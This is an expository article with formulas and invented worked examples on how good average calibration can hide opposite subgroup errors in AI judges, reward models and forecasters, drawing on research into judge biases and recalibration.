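# How good average calibration can hide opposite subgroup errors in AI judges, reward models and forecasters

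## Scores, outcomes and what it means to be calibrated

A forecaster is calibrated when events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Meteorologists used this idea to grade weather forecasts, and machine-learning researchers later adopted it for models that output probabilities. Calibration now matters for AI systems used in place of human evaluators and forecasters, because people use their outputs to rank models, train models and make plans. Developers usually check calibration with one or two figures averaged over all cases. Those figures can look nearly perfect even when the probabilities are too high for one kind of case and too low for another, because the errors cancel.

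### Three systems that state probabilities

An AI judge is a language model used to evaluate other models' answers because human evaluation is slow and expensive. In *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), the judge receives a user's prompt and two anonymous answers, and estimates the probability that a human would prefer the first. Given two explanations of photosynthesis, it might return 0.8. A judge's calibration depends partly on how one obtains this probability. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) compared several methods using a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-5. Asking the judge for the probability that the first answer was better gave an average calibration error of 0.12 per bin of similar cases, compared with 0.27 for the probabilities the model had assigned to its own output tokens.

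A reward model is a network that attaches a single number, the reward, to an answer. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, then use it to steer the training of a language model. To get from two rewards to a probability, the usual route is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $q$ and answers $A$ and $B$,

$$P(A \succ B \mid q) = \sigma\big(r(q,A) - r(q,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

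If $A$ has reward 2.1 and $B$ has 1.3, the difference is 0.8 and the formula gives a probability of about 0.69. Equal rewards give exactly 1/2, and a wider gap pushes the probability towards 0 or 1. Adding 5 to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences, so the absolute level of the rewards can drift from prompt to prompt. For this reason, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, a single reward has no meaning as a probability. The formula gives a probability only for a pair, and one has to measure whether it matches what people actually choose.

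A forecaster gives the probability that an event will happen, such as a candidate winning an election. Current AI forecasters are often pipelines rather than single models. The system from the company Cassi AI breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to turn them into one probability. It led the tournament leaderboard of ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasting, when the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. Their forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a similar result from a more recent contest on the forecasting site Metaculus,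 where ten professionals finished ahead of the ten best bots by a margin too small to distinguish from zero.

### From residuals to calibration

All three systems produce the same kind of data. Call the stated probability the score, $s$, and code what turned out to be true as the outcome, $y$, which is 1 if people preferred answer $A$ or the event happened, and 0 otherwise. The residual of case $i$ is outcome minus score,

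$$e_i = y_i - s_i,$$

and the average bias is the mean residual over all $n$ cases, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i$. A negative average means the scores were too high, a positive one that they were too low. Not everyone subtracts in this order. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, take the judge's probability minus the human one, so their signs need flipping before any comparison.

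The word "overconfident" is also ambiguous, so it is clearer to call scores "too high" or "too low". *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) uses it for scores that are too high on average, which give a negative mean residual. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) uses it for AI judges whose confidence in their own verdicts exceeds their accuracy. Suppose a judge gives the first answer a score of 0.1 in cases where people choose it 30% of the time. The mean residual is +0.2, so the judge is underconfident by the first definition. But it was also 90% sure of the second answer and right only 70% of the time, so it is overconfident by the second definition.

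Average bias is a weak check, because it asks only that the scores be right on the whole. Calibration asks for this at every score value separately. Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, give the standard definition for a yes-or-no outcome, which in the present notation is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid s = v\,] = v \quad \text{for every value } v \text{ that the system states.}$$

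Real data rarely contain enough cases at exactly 0.73 to check this, so evaluators sort cases into bins of similar scores. A reliability diagram plots each bin's outcome rate against its average score. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) explains that points above the diagonal mean the scores are too low. Points below it mean the scores are too high.

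Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. With $n_b$ cases in bin $b$, an outcome rate of $\bar y_b$ and an average score of $\bar s_b$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar y_b - \bar s_b\big|.$$

Two versions of calibration are in use. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, explains the one from image classification, which bins cases by the model's confidence in its top choice and compares that confidence with accuracy. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) bins event forecasts by the stated probability of the event and compares that probability with how often the event occurred. The second version suits judges and forecasters better. When a judge compares two answers, binning by confidence puts a score of 0.2 for the first answer in the same bin as a score of 0.8, because both mean 0.8 confidence in the preferred answer.

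The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared residuals,

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - s_i)^2 ,$$

with lower values better. Always answering 50% earns 0.25, which makes a handy reference point. For a sense of the scale on which AI forecasters compete, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, at 0.117 and a preview of Grok 4.20 a year later at 0.102, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions.

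The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best by stating its true belief, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes. The reason is short. If the event has probability $p$ and the forecaster states $s$, the expected squared residual is

$$p(1-s)^2 + (1-p)s^2 = (s-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The first term vanishes when $s = p$. No choice of score can touch the second.

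### Ten cases by hand

Suppose an AI judge has scored ten pairs of answers, and one person has voted on each pair. The numbers are invented. The second column shows which answer was longer.

| Case | Longer answer | Score $s$ | Outcome $y$ | Residual $y-s$ | Squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | second | 0.9 | 1 | +0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | first | 0.8 | 1 | +0.2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | first | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.64 |
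| 4 | second | 0.7 | 1 | +0.3 | 0.09 |
| 5 | second | 0.7 | 1 | +0.3 | 0.09 |
| 6 | first | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.09 |
| 7 | second | 0.3 | 1 | +0.7 | 0.49 |
| 8 | first | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| 9 | second | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| 10 | first | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.01 |

The residuals sum to zero, so the average bias is 0. The squared residuals sum to 1.54, so the Brier score is 0.154.

For ECE, take two bins, one for scores above 0.5 and one for scores below. The upper bin holds five cases with an average score of 0.78, and people preferred the first answer in four of them, a rate of 0.80. The lower bin has an average score of 0.22 and a rate of 0.20. Each gap is 0.02 and each bin holds half the cases, so

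$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.02.$$

On a reliability diagram both points would sit almost on the diagonal.

That result depends heavily on the choice of bins. If each of the six distinct scores has its own bin, the gaps become 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Weighted by the number of cases, they give an ECE of 0.22, eleven times the earlier figure, from the same ten cases. Neither number is the true one. Wide bins hide real differences between scores, while narrow bins hold so few cases that gaps appear by chance alone. Pavlovic describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance, and it is a good reason to distrust any ECE reported without its bins.

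### Calibrated and useless

A rule that ignores the answers and always returns 0.5 would have a lower ECE than the judge. People preferred the first answer in five of the ten cases, so 0.5 is the base rate, the overall frequency of the outcome. The rule's average bias and ECE are therefore both 0, however the bins are drawn. But the rule can't help anyone choose between two answers, because it gives every pair the same score.

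If a score counts as correct when it falls on the right side of one half, the judge gets eight of ten cases right, while the constant rule can do no better than chance. The judge also has the better Brier score, 0.154 against 0.25. A judge can also be accurate but poorly calibrated. Suppose every score above one half is changed to 0.51 and every score below it to 0.49. Accuracy stays at eight out of ten, but the judge now gives a score of 0.51 in cases where people prefer the first answer 80% of the time. Derr and colleagues describe this as a contrast between useful predictions and trustworthy ones, and a system's predictions can be either one without the other.

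The same example shows that the Brier score does not measure calibration alone. The constant rule is perfectly calibrated on these cases but scores 0.25. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* describes a Brier score of 0 as perfect calibration, but a score of 0 also requires every prediction to be certain and correct. Gaps between the six scores and their outcome rates account for 0.054 of the judge's Brier score of 0.154, and the remaining 0.100 comes from cases that share a score but have different outcomes.

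### What counts as the outcome

The discussion so far has treated $y$ as given. That is mostly reasonable for a forecaster, because the event either happens or doesn't, and anyone can look up the result. ForecastBench asks only about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. The research group Epoch AI observes that this removes the risk that a model has seen the answers in training.

For judges and reward models, the outcome depends on the task. If the task is to decide whether an answer is correct, a checked solution can serve as the outcome. If the task is to predict preference, the outcome is a human vote, and "people prefer $A$" can mean several things. One dataset in *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* holds 53,800 comparisons from users who wrote their own prompts and picked between two answers. In another, human experts compared the answers, and a third takes whichever answer was more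 helpful. Even after correction, the judge's verdicts matched only 68% of the users' votes, compared with 93% of the labels in RewardBench, a benchmark of chosen and rejected answers. Some of that gap is probably due to disagreement among users that no judge could predict, but the experiment cannot separate this from the judge's mistakes.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general treatment of the field, warns that preference labels are not ground truth like the labels in a mathematical dataset. Two reasonable annotators may disagree, and an annotator may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer. A judge can still be calibrated when people disagree. If 70% of people prefer $A$, a score of 0.7 is exactly right, although each vote leaves a residual of +0.3 or −0.7. But a different pool of voters could prefer $A$ at a different rate, and the same score would then be too high or too low.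 Du and colleagues therefore define a judge's calibration relative to a target population and a particular mix of comparisons, and they warn that it may not hold if the mix changes.

To check a predicted preference, an evaluator can collect fifty more votes on the same pair and estimate the share of people who prefer $A$. Pavlovic's "human uncertainty calibration" requires such an estimate for each item. But an election happens only once, so nobody can observe whether 0.7 was the right probability for it. Evaluators can check the forecaster only by pooling that forecast with others that seem comparable.

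### Groups

Pooling raises the question of which cases belong together. A group is any set of cases that one can pick out from features known when the system gives its score. For a judge, *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* uses the order of the two answers, their relative length, and whether either came from the judge's own model family. For a forecaster, the topic of the question or the time left until it resolves would do. Groups may overlap: one comparison can involve both a longer first answer and an answer from the judge's own family. "The cases the judge got wrong" is not a group, because nobody can identify its members until the outcomes are in. For a group $g$ with $n_g$ cases, the mean residual is

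$$\bar e_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} e_i .$$

Average bias, ECE and the Brier score depend only on scores and outcomes, so shuffling or deleting the column for the longer answer in the ten cases would change none of them. A good overall figure can therefore fail to show errors that vary with that column.

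## How opposite errors cancel in overall metrics

Suppose an AI judge gives the first answer a score of 0.7 in each of 1,000 comparisons. The user asked for code in 500 of them (group A) and for an essay in the other 500 (group B). People prefer the first answer in 90% of the code comparisons but only 50% of the essay comparisons. These numbers are made up and, for now, exclude sampling noise.

| Group | Cases | Score | First answer preferred | Outcome rate | Mean residual |
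|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (code) | 500 | 0.7 | 450 | 0.9 | +0.2 |
| B (essays) | 500 | 0.7 | 250 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.7 | 700 | 0.7 | 0 |

A score of 0.7 implies that people will prefer the first answer in 700 of the 1,000 cases, and they do, so the average bias is zero. The ECE is also zero, because every case has the same score and falls in the same bin. Yet 0.7 is wrong for every case, since it is 0.2 too low for code and 0.2 too high for essays. We call this masked miscalibration, where group errors of opposite sign cancel in an overall metric.

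The same thing can happen with a language model's confidence in its own answers. If a model always reports 60% confidence, and its answers are 50% accurate in one set and 70% accurate in another of equal size, its ECE is 0.1 on each set but zero when the sets are pooled.

### Three levels of cancellation

Errors can cancel over all cases, inside one score bin, or inside a named group. They can cancel over all cases without cancelling inside a bin. If the judge's scores were 0.65 for code and 0.75 for essays, with the votes unchanged, the residuals would be +0.25 and −0.25. Average bias would still be zero, because it combines all residuals regardless of score. But an ECE with a separate bin for each score would be 0.25, because the opposite errors would no longer share a bin.

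Whether ECE exposes the opposite errors depends on the bins. Ten equal bins between 0 and 1 separate scores of 0.65 from scores of 0.75. Five equal bins put both between 0.6 and 0.8, where the average score and the outcome rate are both 0.7, so the ECE drops to zero. When the outcome rates are exact, merging bins can lower the ECE or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves this from the triangle inequality, by which the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. Here the gaps of +0.25 and −0.25 average to 0, while their absolute values average to 0.25.

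In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) show that, for any choice of bins, this cancellation can give a model a binned calibration error of zero when its true error is at least 0.49 out of a maximum of 1. For a real image classifier, they measured a calibration error of about 0.02 with the usual 15 bins, but found with finer bins that the error was at least twice that.

Finer bins don't help in the original example because all 1,000 cases have a score of exactly 0.7. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) explains that among language model answers with the same confidence, some are more likely to be correct than the average and others less, so the errors cancel. Inexact cancellation can also mislead. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested their method for mapping local errors on artificial data in three clusters. They raised the true log-odds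 by 1 in one cluster, lowered them by 1 in another and left the third unchanged. At a score of 0.7, this makes the true probabilities about 0.86, 0.46 and 0.70. If the clusters are equally large, the average is 0.675, and a reliability diagram shows a gap of only 0.025.

Computing the mean residual for each group separately exposes the errors if the evaluator splits the cases by subject. But suppose the evaluator splits them by language and finds 600 comparisons in English and 400 in French, each set half code and half essays. In English, 300 residuals averaging +0.2 cancel 300 averaging −0.2, and the same happens in French. Both language groups then have a mean residual of zero at every score level, even though the judge's errors haven't changed.

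*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a medical example with two hospitals and two groups of patients, defined by which data are missing from their records. Conformal prediction outputs a range that should contain the true answer at a stated rate, here 90%. Coverage, the rate at which the ranges actually contain the answer, is 90% in each group when the hospitals are combined. But at one hospital it is 80% in the first group and 100% in the second, and at the other hospital these rates are reversed. Coverage differs from a probability score, but the errors cancel through the same arithmetic.

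Opposite errors may also cancel in real image data. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) looked for hidden differences in accuracy among images that a classifier had scored alike. They found larger differences when every image had the same defect, simulated snow, than when each image had one of 19 defects chosen at random. They guessed, but did not test directly, that the errors from one kind of defect offset those from another.

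### Why the errors have to balance

It may seem a coincidence that the errors for code and essays are exactly equal and opposite. It isn't. If the groups divide up all the cases, the mean residuals satisfy

$$n\,\bar e = n_A\,\bar e_A + n_B\,\bar e_B .$$

Once the overall mean $\bar e$ is zero, it follows that

$$\bar e_B = -\frac{n_A}{n_B}\,\bar e_A .$$

If scores are calibrated on average across two groups, an average error in one group must be offset by an error of the opposite sign in the other. The two errors are the same size when the groups are equal. With 900 code comparisons and 100 essay comparisons, scores that average 0.02 too low for code must average 0.18 too high for essays. The smaller group has the larger error, and evaluators are also more likely to overlook it.

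If the average error is zero, any error in one group must be offset by opposite errors elsewhere. The average would also be zero if every group's error were zero, so it does not show that group errors exist. The same reasoning applies at each score level. If a judge is calibrated at 0.7, the residuals of all cases with that score sum to zero, so if 0.7 is too low for one group, it must be too high for at least one other.

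An overall mean of zero is common, because standard fitting methods produce it. Take logistic regression, where the score is $s_i = \sigma(a + b x_i)$ for some feature $x_i$, and $a$ is the intercept. Fitting means choosing $a$ and $b$ to maximise the log-likelihood

$$\ell = \sum_i \big[\, y_i \log s_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-s_i) \,\big].$$

Raising $a$ slightly changes $\log s_i$ at the rate $1-s_i$, and $\log(1-s_i)$ at the rate $-s_i$. Each case therefore contributes $y_i(1-s_i) - (1-y_i)s_i$ to the slope, which simplifies to $y_i - s_i$, its residual. At the maximum the slope is zero:

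$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a} = \sum_i (y_i - s_i) = 0 .$$

The intercept alone forces the residuals to sum to zero on the data used for fitting. Each additional feature forces the residuals multiplied by that feature to sum to zero as well. *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) writes these conditions together as $\mathbf{x}^\top(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{p})=0$, where $\mathbf{p}$ holds the fitted probabilities.

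A logistic model with only an intercept, fitted to the 1,000 votes, would score every case 0.7 and reproduce the table above. If the developer adds a feature that equals 1 for code and 0 for essays, the residuals must sum to zero within code as well as overall, and therefore within essays too, so the scores become 0.9 for code and 0.5 for essays. In this setting, masked miscalibration comes from leaving out a feature that matters.

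Actuaries call an overall error of zero the balance property, and they want it because the premiums an insurer charges should add up to the claims it pays. *The Balance Property* (Wüthrich, 2026) restates a theorem that guarantees this property for logistic regression and many related models, but only on the data used for fitting. The guarantee comes from the fitting procedure and holds however the data arose, so balance is not evidence that the model is right.

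*Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) gives an example using workers' compensation claims. Errors here are outcome minus prediction, the reverse of the paper's convention, so a positive number means the model underestimates costs. A trivial model that predicts the average cost for every claim has zero bias on the training data. But women's claims contribute +969 to the average error and men's −969, so the model underestimates women's costs and overestimates men's. Boosted decision trees, rescaled to remove their overall bias, still leave +284 and −284. A Poisson regression with gender as a feature brings both to zero on the training data, but on new data they are −105 and −20, so the balance holds only approximately.

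### What recalibration cannot repair

Nothing guarantees this balance for an AI judge that states a probability when prompted. But developers often recalibrate such scores by fitting a function $g$ that maps each score to a new one. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the score by a constant. Platt scaling runs a logistic regression on the score, usually with an intercept, which makes the residuals sum to zero. Isotonic regression also makes them sum to zero, because it fits a non-decreasing step function in which each step equals the outcome rate of the cases on it.

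All three methods use the score and nothing else, and for that reason none of them can fix the example. The proof is short. If two cases have the same score, then $g$ gives them the same new score. All 1,000 cases start at 0.7, so they all end up at some common value $q$. The residuals become $0.9-q$ for code and $0.5-q$ for essays, and these differ by 0.4 whatever $q$ is. The mean squared error against the true rates is

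$$\tfrac12(0.9-q)^2 + \tfrac12(0.5-q)^2 = (q-0.7)^2 + 0.04 .$$

The best choice is $q = 0.7$, which is where the judge started. Recalibration can remove the squared term but never the 0.04.

That remainder is the grouping loss, which is the variance of the true probabilities among cases that share a score, averaged over scores. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove the general result that recalibration leaves the grouping loss unchanged if it keeps different scores different, and can increase it if it merges scores.

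Isotonic regression can even cause opposite errors to cancel. In the version with scores of 0.65 for code and 0.75 for essays, mapping 0.65 to 0.9 and 0.75 to 0.5 would correct both groups' scores. But isotonic regression cannot reverse the order of scores, so it merges the two groups at 0.7. The ECE falls from 0.25 to zero, although each group's error only falls from 0.25 to 0.2. The remaining errors no longer show up in any overall calibration metric.

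Perez-Lebel and colleagues found this cancellation when they tested image classifiers on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects. After recalibration with isotonic regression, the ConvNeXt Tiny network was well calibrated overall, but its confidence was much too high for one group of images and much too low for another. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs like those in the training data. A text classifier showed the same contrast between topics it had trained on and topics it had not. These systems are older and simpler than today's AI judges, but the pattern suggests that masked errors are most likely when a system is given unfamiliar material.

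### The hidden part of the Brier score

Unlike ECE, the Brier score does get worse when scores are wrong for each group. If case $i$ has a true probability of $p_i$, averaging the earlier formula for a single forecast over all cases gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Brier}] = \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i (s_i-p_i)^2}_{\text{mean squared local error}} + \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{minimum}} .$$

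The minimum is what a system would earn by giving every case its true probability. If all code comparisons have a probability of 0.9 and all essay comparisons 0.5, it is

$$\tfrac12(0.9\times0.1) + \tfrac12(0.5\times0.5) = 0.045 + 0.125 = 0.17 .$$

The local error is 0.2 in every case, and its square is 0.04. The judge's Brier score is therefore 0.21.

An evaluator sees only the overall Brier score of 0.21, which a judge with no subgroup errors could also get. Suppose people prefer the first answer with a probability of 70% in each of 1,000 different comparisons. A judge that always gives 0.7 would then give the correct probability every time, and it would also have 700 outcomes of 1, an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.21. An evaluator can't distinguish the two cases with any metric computed only from the scores and outcomes, because these are the same in both.

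It is also possible that some unrecorded feature determines every vote, in which case the minimum would be 0 and the whole 0.21 would be avoidable error. Perez-Lebel and colleagues make the same point about a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15, whose probabilities could be close to optimal or poor.

Repeated votes on each pair of answers can provide information about the lowest achievable Brier score, and so can a better judge's score on the same cases. If a second judge gives 0.9 for code and 0.5 for essays and earns 0.17 on those cases, then at least 0.04 of the first judge's score was avoidable. Splitting the cases by subject reveals the same 0.04 without a second judge. Any such split gives only a lower bound on the avoidable error, because each part may contain further differences. A Brier score reported alone, or next to one from a different set of questions, doesn't show how much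 of the error was avoidable.

### When the mix changes

The errors in the example cancel only because the two groups are equally large. If a share $w$ of the comparisons are essays, the average bias is

$$0.2\,(1-w) - 0.2\,w = 0.2 - 0.4\,w ,$$

which is zero at $w = 0.5$ and nowhere else. Suppose essays grow to 80% of the comparisons. Out of 1,000 cases, people now prefer the first answer in 180 of the 200 about code and 400 of the 800 about essays. That makes 580, where the scores imply 700. The average bias is −0.12, so the judge overstates the first answer's chances by 0.12 on average, and the ECE is 0.12 too.

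The judge has not changed, and neither have people's preferences within each group. The Brier score also rises, from 0.21 to 0.258. Votes on essays are harder to predict, which raises the minimum Brier score from 0.17 to 0.218. The mean squared local error is still 0.04, but the higher Brier score could easily be mistaken for a decline in the judge's quality.

A developer who responds by lowering every score by 0.12 brings the average error back to zero. But the scores for code go from 0.2 too low to 0.32 too low, while those for essays are still 0.08 too high. If the old mix returns, the average score will be too low.

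This arithmetic explains why Du and colleagues tied a judge's calibration to a particular mix of comparisons. The same problem arises in medicine. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) note that university hospitals may treat more patients with the condition in question than regional hospitals do, and that a model's inputs usually explain only part of such differences. In the two-hospital example above, coverage was exactly 90% in both groups of patients. If one hospital supplied 80% of the patients in each group, coverage would be 84% in one group and 96% in the other.

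### Does only the average matter?

Opposite group errors do no harm when someone needs only the total and the mix of groups stays fixed. For example, if someone only wants to know how many of the 1,000 first answers people will prefer, 700 is still the right answer. An insurer checking whether its premiums will cover its claims also needs only a total, but its mix of customers may change because those who are overcharged have a reason to leave.

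The objection extends from totals to decisions. Derr and colleagues argue that one purpose of calibration is to let people estimate accurately how well their decisions will turn out. Suppose a company can replace its current answers with the first answers, gaining 4 points whenever people prefer the new one and losing 6 whenever they don't. A replacement gains points on average if the probability that people prefer the new answer is above 0.6. If every score is 0.7, the company replaces all 1,000 answers and expects $1{,}000 \times (0.7\times4 - 0.3\times6) = 1{,}000$ points, which is exactly what it gets.

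The code replacements earn 1,500 points and the essay replacements lose 500, for a net gain of 1,000. Making only the code replacements would have earned the full 1,500. The calibrated score correctly predicted the policy's overall result but led to the wrong decision in half the cases.

How much a masked error costs depends on where the threshold lies. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, first grant part of the objection: a person who sees only the score can do no better than to apply the threshold to a calibrated version of it. They then bound the loss compared with someone who knows the true probabilities. Let $c$ be the calibrated score, $t$ the threshold, $G$ the grouping loss at that score, and $U$ the stake, here $4+6=10$. For $c \ge t$, the expected loss per case lies between

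$$U\max\{0,\; G-(1-c)(c-t)\} \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{U}{2}\Big(\sqrt{G+(c-t)^2}-(c-t)\Big).$$

With $c=0.7$, $t=0.6$ and $G=0.04$, this gives a range of 0.1 to about 0.62 points. The actual loss is 500 points over 1,000 cases, or 0.5 points per case.

The loss is greatest when the threshold equals the score. If a success gains 3 points and a failure loses 7, the threshold is 0.7. Replacing every answer then gains nothing, while replacing only the answers about code gains 1,000 points. If a success gains 6 points and a failure loses 4, the threshold is 0.4. Both groups' true success rates are above that, so the masked error loses no points. The objection therefore also holds for some decisions, but we can't tell which ones without knowing the true rate in each group.

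Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested how well different metrics predict this loss, using six language models and 14 hate-speech datasets. They measured how much decisions improved with methods that go beyond recalibration, such as retraining a model's last layer. Their estimate of the loss from grouping explained about half the variation in these gains, while ECE and the Brier score each explained at most a tenth.

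When doctors use a risk threshold to decide whom to treat, miscalibration can change who gets treatment. Van Calster and colleagues compare two British models of heart disease risk that ranked patients about equally well. At the usual threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other, which overstated risk, would select 206. The overall figures showed that error. With masked miscalibration, one group would get too much treatment and another too little, but the overall figures would look fine.

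The average is even less relevant to a single patient. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux describe a calibrated model that gives a group of people a 60% risk of cancer, when some are certain to have it and the rest have a 20% risk, so 60% is wrong for everyone in the group. Van Calster and colleagues call a model strongly calibrated if its risks are right for every combination of patient characteristics, but they consider this utopian. In practice, evaluators can only check groups large enough to measure.

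## Opposite errors in AI judges and reward models

When an AI judge compares two answers, its average bias can be zero however good or bad its scores are. This happens when evaluators randomize which answer comes first, as they often do, and the judge treats both orders alike, so that if it scores $A$ at 0.8 against $B$, it scores $B$ at 0.2 against $A$. A reward model always treats both orders alike, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, and $\sigma(-u) = 1-\sigma(u)$.

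Let $s$ be the score for $A$, and let $y$ be 1 if people prefer $A$. When $A$ comes first, the residual is $y-s$. When $B$ comes first, it is

$$(1-y) - (1-s) = -(y-s).$$

Both orders are equally likely, so the average score and the average outcome are both one half for every pair, and the expected residual is zero however bad $s$ is. Even a judge with all its preferences reversed would have an average bias of zero.

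The same is true within any group of pairs chosen without regard to the order of the answers, such as all pairs about code. The earlier example, with scores too low for code and too high for essays, is only possible if the first answer is always of a particular kind, such as a new answer being compared with the current one.

Prompted judges often score the same pair of answers differently depending on their order. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes this position bias among the twelve biases in its benchmark. Suppose a judge scores $A$ at 0.75 when $A$ comes first and scores $B$ at 0.35 when $B$ comes first. The average score of the first answer is then 0.55, while the average outcome is still 0.5, so the average bias is −0.05. In a test with random order, average bias therefore measures only position bias. A common remedy is to run the judge in both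 orders and average the results, which here gives $A$ a score of 0.70. The average bias is then always zero, so it carries no information about the judge's errors.

### Orienting the pairs

To find other errors, an evaluator has to put the answers in a meaningful order, such as the longer answer first. If the shorter answer came first in the test, the evaluator replaces $s$ with $1-s$ and $y$ with $1-y$, which flips the sign of the residual.

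The ten cases worked by hand in the first section have an average bias of zero and an ECE of 0.02 with two bins. The mean residual is −0.24 in the five cases with the longer answer first and +0.24 in the other five. Flipping the sign of the second five residuals, so that all ten refer to the longer answer, gives an overall mean of −0.24, so the judge seems to overrate longer answers.

Ten votes could easily produce this by chance, so here is a larger invented example without noise. In 500 pairs the judge gives the longer answer 0.7, and people prefer it 60% of the time. In another 500 it gives the shorter answer 0.7, and people prefer that one 80% of the time. With the order chosen at random, the evaluator sees this:

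| Score of first answer | Longer answer | Cases | First answer preferred | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | first | 250 | 60% | −0.1 |
| 0.7 | second | 250 | 80% | +0.1 |
| 0.3 | first | 250 | 20% | −0.1 |
| 0.3 | second | 250 | 40% | +0.1 |

People prefer the first answer in 70% of the pairs the judge scores 0.7 and 30% of those it scores 0.3, so average bias and expected calibration error (ECE) are both zero. But if the pairs are reordered so that the longer answer always comes first, the residuals average −0.1, because the judge overstates the longer answer's chance of being preferred by 0.1 in all 1,000 pairs.

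An evaluator can orient a pair only by a feature that differs between the two answers, such as length or whether an answer comes from the judge's own model family. Subject doesn't work, because both answers respond to the same prompt. But the evaluator can group the oriented pairs by subject, which might reveal that the judge overrates longer answers about code and underrates longer essays.

### Jargon, vagueness and flattery

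*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examines five features of style: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions into two versions that differed mainly in how much of that feature they had. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models and three AI judges.

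The reward models chose answers with jargon or vague claims much more often than people did, but chose sycophantic answers slightly less often, so the two errors have opposite signs. The AI judges, by contrast, chose sycophantic answers more often than people did (about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50%).

These figures count choices, not probabilities, so they show the direction of an error but not its size on the probability scale. The paper uses "miscalibration" to mean the share of pairs on which a model and the human majority disagreed, which is different from calibration error. For sycophancy, that share was 40.6% among the reward models, even though their total number of flattering choices was close to the human total, so they must have chosen flattery too often in some pairs and too rarely in others. With three votes per pair, some of this disagreement is probably noise.

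The researchers then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with more of the feature always lost. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but disagreement on sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models already favored flattering answers less than people did, and the training widened that gap.

### Judges that pass almost everything

Many judges score a single answer as correct (1) or incorrect (0) instead of comparing answers. The average score is the pass rate, which developers often report as the accuracy of the model that wrote the answers.

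*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of judge on feedback about 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen language models each wrote feedback on every program, then judged the feedback from all fourteen. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so accepting all of it would have been right about 92.5% of the time.

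Take 96% and 25% as illustrative rates. If a share $\theta$ of the answers is correct, the judge passes 96% of those and 75% of the rest, so its pass rate is

$$p = 0.96\,\theta + 0.75\,(1-\theta) = 0.75 + 0.21\,\theta .$$

| Answers correct | Judge's pass rate | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96.0% | +0.04 |
| 95% | 95.0% | 0.00 |
| 92.5% | 94.4% | −0.02 |
| 70% | 89.7% | −0.20 |

When 950 of 1,000 answers are correct, the judge wrongly rejects 38 of the correct answers and wrongly passes about 38 of the 50 incorrect ones. These errors cancel, so the pass rate is accurate. When only 70% of the answers are correct, the pass rate is about 90%, so a 25-point drop in accuracy lowers the pass rate by only about 5 points. An evaluator who validated the judge on a strong model's answers could conclude that its pass rates are accurate, then use it on a weak model and miss most of the difference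 in accuracy.

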